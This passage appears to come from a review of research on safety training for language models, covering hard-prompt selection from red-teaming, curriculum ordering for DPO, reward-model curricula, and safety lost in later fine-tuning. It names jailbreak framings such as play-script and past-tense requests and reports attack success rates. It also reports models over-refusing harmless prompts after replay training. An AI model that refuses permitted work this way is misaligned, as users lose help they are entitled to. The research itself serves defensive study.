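Hajra and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of the failures. But their method also found harmful answers to more prompts, so the model may have trained on more failures. One detail supports their explanation, which is that the starting rate of 75% matches a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AdvBench requests. In that setting, beam search found harmful answers to 88% of prompts and random sampling to 75%, but the beam-search answers were more alike. If the training used that model and those requests, beam search gave less protection despite finding failures on more prompts, because its failures were less varied. A cleaner test would train on the same number of harmful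 answers per prompt from each method. It would also measure over-refusal, since every positive example in this experiment was a refusal.

### Hard is not the same as varied

Selecting hard cases can make a dataset broader or narrower, depending on the pool. Suppose most of the pool consists of direct requests that the model already refuses. Choosing by failure rate removes them and leaves the disguised requests, so a small dataset covers more attack styles. But suppose the model fails 60% of the time when a request is part of a play script and 15% of the time when it is in the past tense. The same rule then fills the dataset with play scripts, and training may not fix the past-tense weakness.

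Gupta and colleagues don't report which tactics or harm categories made up their hardest half, so either could have happened. They suggest that future scores should also reflect how severe and how varied a prompt's harmful answers are. They also scored the prompts before training, so once a model has learned to handle play scripts, the remaining scripts stay at the top of the list even though they are no longer hard. Repeating the scoring partway through training would move the past-tense prompts up.

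Selecting for coverage has the opposite weakness, because it can fill the training set with unusual prompts that the model already refuses. Chen and colleagues' random perturbations had a similar problem. Researchers could separate the effects of difficulty and variety by drawing four sets of equal size from one pool: random prompts, the hardest prompts, the most varied prompts, and the most varied prompts among those the model fails. Testing models trained on each set against attack styles missing from the pool would show whether hard prompts help by themselves or only when they are also varied.

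### Easy first, or shuffled

*Curriculum learning* means training on easy examples before hard ones. A fair test compares it with training on the same examples in shuffled order. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) makes this comparison for DPO.

They first had to clean their data. In one popular preference dataset, 82% of the "better" answers were unsafe, because the labels marked only the safer of two answers. In another, 87% of the "worse" answers were safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe better answer and an unsafe worse one reduced 92,840 pairs to 10,931. They then scored how easy each pair was for a given model:

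m = similarity(model's answer, safe answer) − similarity(model's answer, unsafe answer)

A high score means the model already answers much as it should. The researchers trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that other developers had altered to remove refusals, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table shows results averaged over the three models for three benchmarks of harmful requests and two kinds of attack.

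| Training | Difference from shuffled DPO | Harmful answers (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled DPO | – | 23.5 | 34.6 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | Order only | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| Growing pool | Order, and how often each pair appears | 13.9 | 23.9 |
| Three stages, shuffled within each | Order of stages, and an updated reference model | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| Three stages with growing pools | All of these | 9.9 | 15.7 |

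Only the fixed order isolates the effect of ordering, because it leaves the content unchanged. It lowered the rate in all 15 combinations of model and test, by four to five points on average, though several of the differences for Qwen were smaller than the variation between runs. Ordering therefore accounts for some of the full method's improvement, but less than a third.

The growing pool changes more than the order. After a fraction t of training, the model draws from the easiest √t of the pairs. A pair at position d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, becomes available at t = d². Its expected number of appearances, relative to the average, is therefore

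∫ from d² to 1 of dt/√t = 2(1 − d)

The easiest pairs appear about twice as often as average and the hardest almost never. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the hardest pairs, some of which could have wrong labels.

The staged methods also update the reference model, the fixed copy that DPO normally keeps the trained model close to. Each update lets the model move further from where it started. Kumar and colleagues didn't try updating it over three random stages, so it's unclear how much the order of the stages contributed. The full method refused at most about 1% of harmless XSTest prompts, so its safety did not come from obvious over-refusal.

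Ordering the examples well didn't make up for thin coverage. In harm categories that each supplied less than 5% of the training prompts, harmful answers fell from 29.7% with shuffled DPO to 7.5% with the full method. In the better-covered categories, they fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, and harmful answers remained about 1.7 times as common in the thinly covered categories. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger in those categories.

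Halving the data had very different effects on two datasets. With half of the cleaned pairs, Qwen's average rate of harmful answers under the full method rose from 4% to 46%, which is worse than shuffled DPO on all the data. With half of a larger dataset, it rose only from 23% to 24%. The larger dataset had about ten pairs per prompt, so dropping half of the pairs at random would have eliminated few prompts entirely. This fits the variance formula, in which losing repeats matters less than losing prompts. However, half of the larger dataset is still more data than all of the smaller one, and these were single runs.

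Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, found a larger effect of order when training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning. Their easy pairs matched an answer from a model prompted to behave well with one from a model prompted to behave badly. Their hard pairs matched two ordinary answers, and intermediate pairs matched an ordinary answer with a prompted one. They trained reward models on the same four blocks of pairs in different orders, then used those reward models to train chat models. GPT-4o compared the chat models' answers with those of the original models for harmlessness. The Llama model won 93% of comparisons with the easy block first, 86% with the blocks in random order and 80% with the hard block first. For a small Gemma model, the figures were 92%, 85% and 82%, in the same order.

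The random order shuffled whole blocks, not individual pairs, so training could still end on a long run of easy pairs. Fully mixing the pairs might have worked better. The win rates also don't measure over-refusal or resistance to attacks. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare shuffled safety data with the same data ordered by harm category or attack strength.

Whole training objectives can also be ordered. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), training for harmlessness before helpfulness gave an average score of 86.25%, compared with 82.09% for the reverse order. The paper describes these scores as comparable, although the gap is about as large as the effect of order alone in the DPO experiment.

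### Training that comes after safety data

Later training on ordinary tasks can undo safety training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a Mistral and a Llama model on summarising, coding and question answering, one after another, in all six possible orders, and found that the order changed how much safety the models lost. After this training, attacks succeeded on average 68.7% of the time against Mistral and 33.5% against Llama.

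Replaying earlier data during the later tasks lowered these rates to 7.4% and 1.1%, and it worked in every order. But Mistral then refused 61.5% of the harmless prompts in a difficult over-refusal test, up from 13.0% before any of this training. Its scores on the three tasks did not reveal the problem because none of those tasks contains requests that look harmful.
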